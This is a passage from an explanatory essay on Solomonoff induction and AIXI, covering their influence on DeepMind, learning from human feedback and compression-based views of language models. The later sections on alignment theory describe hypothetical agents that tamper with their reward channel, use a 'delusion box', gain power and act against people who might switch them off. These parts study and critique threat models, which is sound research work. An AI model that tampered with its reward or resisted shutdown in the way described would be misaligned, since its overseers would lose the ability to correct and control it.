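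The results also depended on how the digits were presented. Larger Qwen models at first seemed to treat complexity more as the exact mixture did, while the Gemma models showed the reverse, but putting a space after each digit removed much of the apparent trend. The test ignored any probability that a model gave to text other than digits, which was as much as 83% for one model. The results are strong evidence that these models lack the reference mixture's guarantee on digit sequences, but weak evidence about the effect of scale or about how models behave on ordinary text. Exact references like this are still the best way to make progress. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) builds another by running every program up to a fixed length in a language with five instructions.

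The results of a smaller experiment in the revised paper are awkward for both sides. Predictors received the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and had to predict the next 64. A tiny transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right, hardly better than guessing. A mixture of the candidate programs that fitted the 16 bits got 65% when shorter programs had more weight and 75% when all had equal weight. The mixtures had an advantage over the transformer because the candidates included the right answer.

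### The forecast about self-improvement

Zenil's January paper also forecasts, in its full title, that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". The argument concerns models that train on their own output. If an event has a probability of one in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 examples for its successor, there is a 37% chance that the event never appears among them. A successor that fits those examples closely may then assign the event zero probability, and later generations have no way to recover it. Other errors also accumulate because nothing corrects them.

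He concluded that progress would require systems that search for explicit programs, guided by algorithmic probability. His method runs large numbers of small Turing machines and counts how often each output appears. He made an exception for settings where a formal, executable environment, such as the rules of a game, decides what is correct. He also claimed that existing generative models could only recombine their training data and could not produce new truths.

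This large exception covers any mathematics that a proof checker can verify, because the checker, rather than the model, determines whether a proof is correct. A model that finds new theorems this way does not contradict Zenil's theorem about models that learn only from themselves, but it counts against the claim that such models can only recombine their training data.

The revised paper drops several of the original claims. It says that self-training does not always lead to collapse, gives no date or probability for general AI, and accepts that a neural network could do the necessary work internally. It also withdraws an argument that program search escapes the rule that processing data cannot add information about its source. The January version said that the universal prior supplies extra information from outside. A neural network's simplicity bias would do so in the same sense, so the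 argument did not distinguish program search from neural networks.

The remaining claim is that a self-improving system needs a test it does not control. In the revised paper's experiment, a program-searching system that trained on its own predictions for 14 rounds stayed at 54% accuracy, while one that received a true bit of the hidden sequence in each round reached 99%. This is sensible but hardly surprising, since the second system got more data. The forecast has become hard to test. A language model that writes a proof and submits it to a checker now satisfies the requirement for symbolic synthesis. If the forecast instead meant that progress would need Zenil's own method of enumerating small Turing machines, the revised paper no longer supports it, since it concedes that other methods might do the same job.

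## Did the theory influence the general AI systems that were built?

The theory had a much clearer influence on some of the people who built general AI systems than on the systems' designs. One of Hutter's students co-founded DeepMind, and another became head of alignment at OpenAI. DeepMind researchers used predictors related to the theory in experiments on Atari games, but those predictors are not part of today's large language models. It is harder to tell whether the theory encouraged developers to train ever larger predictors, because they had other good reasons to do so.

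### From Lugano to DeepMind

Legg was interested in general AI before he knew Hutter's theory. Around 2001, while working as a software engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, the forecast he drew from this led him to return to university. He began his doctorate in Lugano in 2003. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to develop artificial general intelligence. Legg became its chief scientist and later led its work on general AI safety.

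Veness, who had built Monte-Carlo AIXI, also joined DeepMind, as did Orseau, Lattimore and Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students. Legg recruited Hutter in 2019. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, had co-authored the Monte-Carlo AIXI paper. But he was already working on search methods for Go by then, so he probably brought ideas from Go to AIXI rather than the reverse. These careers show that DeepMind valued people who had worked on the theory. They are weaker evidence that it valued the theory itself, since anyone good at probability and reinforcement learning would have been useful there.

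In an October 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg still thought of intelligence as the ability to perform well across many different tasks. But he no longer wanted a universal measure, because its results depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine and no one can compute it. He proposed human intelligence as the natural standard instead. A machine would count as generally intelligent if it matched people on a wide range of cognitive tests and people who then looked for a task it failed could not find one.

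One could still describe this as the Legg–Hutter measure with a reference machine that favours human environments, as Legg suggested. But in practice the new test doesn't use program length, and the theory doesn't help anyone choose the tasks.

### Leike and learning from human feedback

When Leike began to study AIXI in 2012, deep learning did not yet dominate the field, and it was unclear how anyone would build general AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that AIXI seemed a great starting point because one could prove things about it, even though it could never run. His proofs undermined much of what Hutter had claimed for it. Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* describes his later move from theory to experiments. He spent four years at DeepMind and, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), joined OpenAI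 in early 2021. In 2023 he and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever began jointly leading the company's project on aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

In the AIXI equation, a reward arrives with every percept, but the equation doesn't specify its source. Leike's later work was about finding one. In 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, he imagined someone who buys a household robot and wants to teach it what to do without being an expert in reinforcement learning. This person could not write a reward function but could easily say which of two attempts was better.

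*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Leike and Legg wrote in 2017 with Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others, turned such comparisons into a reward. People watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score, and the method treats the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

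Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its log loss on the choices people made. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's scores as its reward. In 2022, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions instead of just continuing text.

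Leike kept the idea of an agent that maximises reward, but dropped the assumption that a suitable reward already exists. The method does not use a universal prior, and Christiano, the paper's first author, had not come from Hutter's group, so there is little basis for crediting the theory with the method. But the theory may have helped its students see the problem early, because it defines an ideal agent without specifying the agent's goal, and that omission is hard to overlook. ML Anthology's list of Leike's papers, *Leike, Jan*, includes several more on learned rewards with Legg, and one from 2020 with both Legg and Orseau.

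### General agents and Atari games

In 2013 Marc Bellemare, Veness and two colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games. They called it "an evaluation platform for general agents". A program that does well on one game may be using tricks that work only in that game, so researchers began to judge their methods by results across the whole collection.

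This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments, and Veness had worked with both of them. How much the suite owed to the definition is unclear, because testing a general program on many games is a fairly obvious idea. The suite also leaves out the most distinctive part of the Legg–Hutter measure, weighting environments by simplicity. Researchers usually give every game equal weight instead. Under the Legg–Hutter measure, Atari games, like chess, take so many bits to describe that playing one perfectly would add practically nothing to an agent's score. The games were also designed by people for other people to play.

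In 2012, Hutter hoped that a variant of Monte-Carlo AIXI would teach itself to play hundreds of such games. DeepMind came close to this goal with DQN, described in a 2015 *Nature* paper. DQN used the same design and settings for dozens of games, though DeepMind trained a separate neural network on each. Veness co-wrote the paper, but DQN's network learned to estimate future reward directly from the screen, without context trees or a model of the game. DQN explored by sometimes pressing buttons at random.

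### Context trees as a guide to exploration

Random button presses rarely work in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to get past many traps before scoring anything. One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Counting past visits to each screen doesn't work, because two screens are hardly ever identical and almost every count would be zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem with a predictor closely related to the one in Monte-Carlo AIXI.

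Their predictor, based on context tree switching, a relative of context tree weighting, assigns a probability to each whole screen. Let ρ be the probability it gives a screen just before seeing it, and ρ′ the probability it would give the same screen again immediately afterwards. If the predictor worked by counting, with N earlier sightings among n screens, these would be

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

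Solving the two equations gives the "pseudo-count"

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the predictor's probability for a screen rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after one sighting. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01, or 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice before. A large rise after one sighting must mean that the predictor had been trained on little that was similar. The predictor also learns from screens that look alike, so a new arrangement of familiar objects gets a count above zero.

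Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) to the game's reward. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.036 for the one in the example, and 0.005 once the pseudo-count reaches 100. With it, a version of DQN learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames of training. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. One run reached 6,600 points and kept scoring at that level.

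The bonus had a smaller effect across the whole suite. Another learning algorithm, A3C, failed on 15 of 60 games, meaning it never scored 50% better than random play. Adding the bonus reduced the number of failures to 10. Random exploration was already good enough for many of the other games.

The paper also drew on Schmidhuber's idea that an agent should look for experiences that improve its ability to compress its past. In the example, the second sighting of the screen would take 0.58 fewer bits to encode than the first (log₂(0.03/0.02)). Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a suitable mixture of models, this saving is at least as large as how much the experience changes the probabilities the mixture assigns to its models. They also showed that a bonus proportional to the saving alone can produce too little exploration, and that a bonus based on the square root of the pseudo-count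 is safer.

This is the best example of the theory's tools improving a deep learning system, but neural networks soon replaced the predictor as well. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the context trees with a neural network to test whether a better predictor would lead to better exploration. The pseudo-count formula still worked because it applies to any predictor that gives a screen a higher probability after training on it.

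Gated linear networks, which Veness, Lattimore, Hutter and others developed at DeepMind, were a more ambitious attempt to bring methods from data compression into machine learning. They generalise a technique from Mahoney's PAQ compressors for combining several predictions of the next bit. Every unit in a gated linear network predicts the final answer, whereas in an ordinary neural network only the last layer does, and backpropagation passes information about its error back through the earlier layers. Each gated linear unit combines the previous layer's predictions, using weights that depend on the input, and adjusts those weights to reduce its own log loss. This makes learning fast and easier to analyse, which is useful for data that arrive one item at a time. But the leading language models use transformers and backpropagation.

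### Sutskever's argument from compression

The most direct evidence that the theory influenced language models comes from a lecture Sutskever gave at Berkeley in August 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that he spoke about an idea from 2016 because he could not discuss OpenAI's current technical work. He said the idea had really affected how he thought about unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels or answers.

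He began with the puzzle of why learning to predict raw text or images should help a network do anything else. In supervised learning, a network trains on examples with the right answers. If it fits many more examples than it has degrees of freedom, statistics guarantees that it will usually do well on new examples from the same source. There is no such guarantee when a network learns from raw data and is then used for a different task, because the data might be pure noise, with nothing useful to learn.

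In the transcript *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever treats a huge collection of unlabelled data, X, and the data for a task, Y, as two files to compress. A good compressor given both files together will use patterns in X to shorten Y. Suppose that X compresses to 1,000 megabytes on its own and Y to 10, but the two together compress to 1,004. The 6 megabytes saved measure how much the files have in common.

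The ideal compressor for Y would find the shortest program that prints Y when it is allowed to read X. The length of this program is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(Y | X). For any other compressor C that can also read X,

K(Y | X) ≤ (size of Y compressed by C) + (length of C's code) + a constant,

because one possible program consists of C's code followed by its compressed file. The ideal therefore has low regret compared with every real compressor. If X contains anything that helps with Y, no rival can make much better use of it, and if X contains nothing helpful, nobody else could have done better either.

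No computer can calculate K(Y | X), so Sutskever proposed neural networks as a way to approximate it. He argued that a large network is a small computer whose program is its parameters. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, then amounts to a search through programs, and larger networks come closer to ideal compression. He also argued that compressing X and Y together is practically as good as compressing Y with access to X, which matters because a network can train on a huge data set but can't take all of it as input at once. Ordinary training already compresses X and Y together, since the total log loss is the compressed size of the data, apart from the space needed to store the network.

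Sutskever described iGPT as a test. In this 2020 experiment, OpenAI trained transformers to predict images one pixel at a time. The researchers then attached a simple classifier to one of the network's inner layers to try to recognise the objects in the images. Networks that predicted pixels better also learned better features for recognising objects. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but did not quite match the best unsupervised methods of the time on the larger ImageNet collection.

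The argument is elegant, but it proves less about real networks than it seems to. In the example with 1,004 megabytes, a compressor could miss everything that X and Y have in common and still produce a file only 0.6% larger than the best one. Compressing the joint data almost ideally therefore guarantees very little about the task. Gradient descent also searches programs of a fixed size and running time, and nobody has proved that it finds the shortest ones. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* discusses another difference, raised by someone in the audience. The order of the data affects a network's training but, in the analogy, doesn't affect the data's Kolmogorov complexity. The iGPT result shows that prediction and recognition improve together, but almost any theory would lead one to expect this from larger networks.

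Sutskever conceded that one can explain what GPT models do without mentioning compression. They learn what text tends to come next in internet documents, and a document that repeats a pattern will probably keep repeating it. His testimony is good evidence that the theory influenced his thinking before OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, but he did not name a design decision he would have made differently without it.

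### How deployed systems differ from universal agents

The systems that companies deployed share the theory's emphasis on prediction, but they differ from a universal agent in most other ways.

| | Universal agent | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a good predictor | Weighs all programs, favouring short ones | Adjusts the parameters of one large network by gradient descent |
| Early knowledge | Little or none, unless its history supplies it | Huge collections of human text |
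| Training signal | One stream of reward | Log loss on text, then human feedback and rewards for completed tasks |
| Time horizon | A whole lifetime | Usually one answer or one task |
| Learning during use | Continues for life | Adapts within a task, usually with fixed parameters |

Time horizon is an important difference between AIXI and models trained with episodic reinforcement learning. In episodic training, each task, such as a maths problem, is a separate episode, and the model receives a reward when it finishes. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to high rewards more likely. A reward in one episode does not depend on what happens in later ones. AIXI chooses every action to maximise a single total reward, so it would accept a low reward today in exchange for a larger one years later.

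Reward also has a different purpose in language models than in Hutter's theory, where the agent's goal is by definition to maximise it. Developers of language models use reward to produce behaviour that people want, and they can change it if it produces the wrong behaviour. Users normally give the finished model no reward. Training may still produce a model that tries to get high scores, but this would be a side effect and not part of the system's definition.

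### Did scaling vindicate the theory?

Legg thinks that it largely did. In the 2023 interview, he said that what had happened was "very aligned with what I wrote about in my thesis". He argued that building an extremely good sequence predictor would solve much of the problem, and that researchers could then add search and a reward, as in AIXI, to make a powerful agent. His thesis also discussed testing intelligence by how well a machine fills in missing words, which resembles how language models are trained. Hutter expressed a similar view in February 2020, before GPT-3, when he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter* that he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction.

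Legg added that models would need search to truly go beyond their training data. His example was AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated that a human player was unlikely to choose the move, and only its search ahead showed that the move was very good. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning and into models that reason at length before they answer. This order, with a general predictor first and more capable agents built on top of it, fits Legg's account well.

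But universal induction is not needed to explain the same success. Around 1950, Claude Shannon was already measuring how well people could predict English text, and minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, a much older statistical method. Engineers kept enlarging their models because larger ones worked better. Even Legg based his forecast of general AI on growing computing power and data, which would help anyone who found an algorithm that could use them, whether or not it drew on Solomonoff's theory.

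The second explanation seems to fit the methods better. Solomonoff's theory sets the goal of predicting as well as possible, but it doesn't specify transformers, gradient descent or internet text as the means. The first explanation is more convincing for the general direction. Many AI researchers before 2015 would have disagreed that predicting sequences was most of what general intelligence required, and Legg and Hutter were right to take the idea seriously. However, DeepMind spent much of its first decade on agents that learned to play games, while the most general systems grew out of predicting text.

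### Should generality be the aim?

The theory's main legacy may be an aim, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the aim was not a good one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the paper's four authors. The paper rejects the Legg–Hutter definition as "not feasible", because no system with finite resources can perform well in all computable environments. A system that divided a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. The paper also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method is best for every problem.

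Goldfeder and colleagues also don't accept humans as an example of general intelligence. They point out that an ordinary computer can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, and argue that he seems good at chess only because other people are worse. Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected in December 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest.

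They would prefer to aim for systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They point out that many large models already send different inputs to different groups of parameters, which they regard as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

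Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the Legg–Hutter measure. The no-free-lunch theorems treat all possible problems as equally likely, whereas the measure gives most of its weight to simple environments, so an agent doesn't have to spread its effort evenly. The more serious problem is that those weights depend on an arbitrary choice of machine and give almost no credit for complicated tasks that people care about. Legg had already abandoned the universal measure in favour of human tasks, partly for this reason. The Decoder's later report, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, describes his minimum standard for general AI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can.

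The compression experiments give mixed evidence on specialisation. Small networks compressed text best when trained only on text, but the far larger Chinchilla compressed images and speech better than specialised programs did. A fixed budget may favour specialised models, though a large enough general model can sometimes beat them by using patterns shared by different kinds of data.

Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. This seems wrong, because an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework does not know in advance which environment it is in. It loses reward while it works out what to do, so slow learners get lower scores. Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal measures much the same thing on a narrower set of tasks, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to include.

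## Which problems did alignment theory take from AIXI?

Alignment theory, the study of how to make advanced AI do what people intend, took several of its central problems from AIXI. The AIXI equation specifies exactly what the agent maximizes and how it chooses actions, so researchers could work out how such an agent would go wrong even though nobody could build one. They found that it would take control of its reward signal instead of earning reward as intended, and that it cannot represent itself as part of the world or model another agent as powerful as itself. Theorists have since fixed some of these faults in theory, but they disagree about whether the faults matter for systems trained on human text.

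### The delusion box

Hutter had already imagined a robot that threatens its teacher to get more reward. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky made a similar argument on a mailing list in 2005. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward, so people could not use that channel to train it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned this argument into a formal model. Everything the agent observes first passes through a device they call a delusion box, which initially changes nothing. In each round, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The program can rewrite the observation, including the reward.

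A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r the average reward it would expect without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per round. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

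P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

Replacing reward with another aim often fails too. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that wants to reach a goal. Its observations determine whether it has succeeded, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes two, the agent will use the box as soon as P exceeds 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly makes the box print something easy to predict. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment has a reason to avoid the box, because it learns nothing from fake observations.

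Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best candidate for general AI. That conclusion seems premature. Such an agent would not deceive itself, but its goal gives it no reason to protect people from its experiments.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward maximiser with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so only interference with the code can reduce that reward. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. They present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems.

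*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* summarises Bill Hibbard's answer, which is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants a clean room then gains nothing by covering its camera, because its model still represents the room as dirty. Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. A harder problem is that the agent learns its own model, so someone has to identify which part of it represents the room.

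### How an agent could discover tampering

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne asked in 2022 whether an agent would learn to tamper even if its designers always gave it the right reward. Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test this by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent then tries to control what the camera reads.

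The argument depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | What would break it |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of reward, at least as well as people do | A task so narrow that fixed habits are enough |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent that cares only about its next reward |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis | A task in which the camera hypothesis is far more complicated |
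| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | A very limited set of actions |
| It is possible for it to gain enough power to secure its reward | Effective physical limits on what it can do |
| It would beat people in a contest for control | People who can still outmanoeuvre it |

A made-up example illustrates the second and third assumptions. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.7 per round, gives up one round's reward to run the test, and would receive 1 per round by tampering. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of one half, the test is worthwhile when 0.5 × 0.3 × n exceeds 0.7, where n is the number of rounds left, so five rounds are enough. If the probability is one in a million, the agent needs more than 2.3 million rounds.

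In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth and a computer that records the result. But for an agent whose work requires a detailed model of computers and cameras, the second hypothesis adds little complexity. Developers might try to rule it out by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that marks the resulting reward as invalid. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

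An agent in control of its camera could still lower the risk of losing it, perhaps from one in a million to one in ten million. Threats would include asteroids and people who want to switch the agent off. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would eventually leave no energy for people, because more energy could always reduce the risk further.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen added up deliberately optimistic probabilities for each way humanity might survive. He gave 48% to people preventing dangerous agents, 3% to there being almost no careless developers of such agents, and 10% to at least one assumption failing in every such agent. These total 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. The 3% figure requires near certainty that, unless stopped, at least ten developers would eventually run very advanced long-term planners without guarding against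 this problem, and the six assumptions do not establish that.

### Reward as a teaching signal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a system can learn from reward without wanting it. Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a maths problem. Training strengthens whatever steps led to correct answers, such as checking the algebra. The model may never represent the grader. If it never tampers with the grader during training, no reward will strengthen tampering.

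Short episodes weaken the incentive further, because a plan to gain power next week earns nothing for today's answer.

Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. For example, a system that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that if it is to do well. Cohen expects that a system with this strategy would use it elsewhere too. His critics point out that human brains learn from reward signals, but people mostly don't try to maximise those signals. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, so they are not pure reinforcement learners.

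The video game example is a good argument that a capable general learner will model where its reward comes from, but it doesn't establish that reward is the learner's ultimate goal. A person can use the score to work out the point of a game and still have no interest in points gained by cheating. Whether a trained system resembles this person or pursues reward for its own sake depends on its training. The AIXI equation can't settle that question because it defines reward as the goal.

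### An agent outside its world

None of the environment programs in AIXI's mixture contains the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks.

Yudkowsky and others illustrated the problem with an anvil. If AIXI ran on a real computer, it might drop an anvil on that computer to see what would happen. It has no hypothesis in which its equation stops determining its actions. It could learn from experience that minor damage lowers its reward, but it could not learn from its own destruction.

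The closest thing to death in the theory is an environment program that stops printing. Because programs can stop, the universal prior's probabilities can add up to less than one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but argues that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance of what comes next. Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter described in 2016 how, under the death interpretation, the agent's attitude to death depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and death means zero reward from then on, the agent avoids death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it seeks death instead, although the same change would make no difference to an agent with a fixed lifetime.

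The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, based much of its technical research on gaps like these. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), two of its researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, described them as aspects of one problem. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. They call AIXI "dualistic" because it is like Alexei. Emmy has no fixed boundary between herself and her environment. She can change herself or build a successor, and parts of her may work against the whole. Hostile programs in the universal prior raise the same worry.

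Emmy is also smaller than her world, while AIXI is larger than anything it models. This makes the regret bound less useful. If the world is too big for any of Emmy's hypotheses to describe exactly, she can still predict almost as well as her best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still predict poorly.

An obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to use the universal prior to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter investigated it in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept repeats its choice. A predictor that learned this rule would lose only a finite number of bits in total, so the probability it gave to the whole series of percepts would level off above zero. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some series of actions, the probability the universal prior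 gives to the percepts falls to zero.

The lost probability goes to programs that stop printing. Rescaling the forecasts to add up to one, as Solomonoff did, lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment. It is not yet known whether this also works when the environment is partly random. The actions that cause the failure form an uncomputable sequence chosen to defeat the predictor, and the agent might never choose them itself. The failure is therefore much narrower than researchers had assumed.

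### Predicting one's own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same idea into a fuller theory. The agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that include itself, so it has to predict its own behaviour along with everything else. It can then treat its own actions as evidence about similar agents.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In classical game theory, the agent should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 3q, and defecting has an expected value of q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, about 71%.

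This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action with the best expected outcome, counting what the action is evidence for as well as what it causes. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so an agent following it should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is rational.

The universal prior links similar agents. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies of it take only slightly more, while two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for every universal machine, the prior contains arbitrarily strong links between some agents and their environments. But the examples in the proof are contrived, and the strength of any particular link depends on the machine.

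Self-prediction does not solve the problem of dogmatic priors and could make it worse. An agent with a dogmatic prior never tries an action because it expects a disaster. The paper also uses such a prior to disprove a conjecture about Self-AIXI, the earlier agent that predicts its own behaviour. With some universal machines, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act as well as its own beliefs would allow. The paper's positive results require the agent to assign some probability to the actual universe, including itself and any similar agents, which is hard to arrange.

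### Agents that model each other

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability to what the others will actually do.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI. A less extreme version of this problem arises when two players, A and B, each consider ten strategies that the other might use. A's best response to its ten will usually not be among the ten that B considers. Adding it to B's list changes B's best response, which may then be missing from A's list, and so on.

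Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano solved this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. Such an oracle answers whether a program prints a 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold, which avoids a contradiction like the one in Putnam's diagonal argument. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will print a 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, which is exactly at the threshold, so the answers are consistent.

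In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the whole class. An AIXI-like agent can therefore include others of its kind among its hypotheses. Bayesian agents may still explore too little to learn the best response, but they proved that agents using Thompson sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment.

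Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. One reason is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an algorithm can keep refining the agent's choices for as long as it runs. Nobody has proved as good a result for ordinary AIXI. They also consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

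### Uncertainty about logic

An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. For example, it may know how to calculate the digits of pi but not have time to reach a particular one. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of every theorem. Solomonoff induction likewise assumes a reasoner that can work out all such consequences, since it takes the output of every program into account.

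Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and a separate process gradually proves more statements. The prices count as rational if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

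If the market keeps pricing claims of the form "this distant digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share in each claim. It would have to pay out $1 on about one claim in ten, so it would make an average profit of 10 cents per share, or about $100 on 1,000 claims. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

Each program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict all the data, whereas a trader only has to notice one kind of mistake. The algorithm gives each trader a budget and chooses prices each day at which all the traders together can gain almost nothing. Unlike the universal prior, these prices are computable.

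The market can also price statements about itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and therefore too cheap, and if it were clearly above, the statement would be false and too expensive. The price approaches 50 cents, and the rules prevent traders from reacting sharply to tiny differences around that point. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in a similar way, by answering at random at the threshold.

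Putnam's argument still applies to this market, because slower programs that are not among its traders can find patterns it misses. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. *Logical Induction* is therefore a definition of good reasoning under limited computation, much as AIXI is a definition of good action without such limits.

### Do these problems apply to language models?

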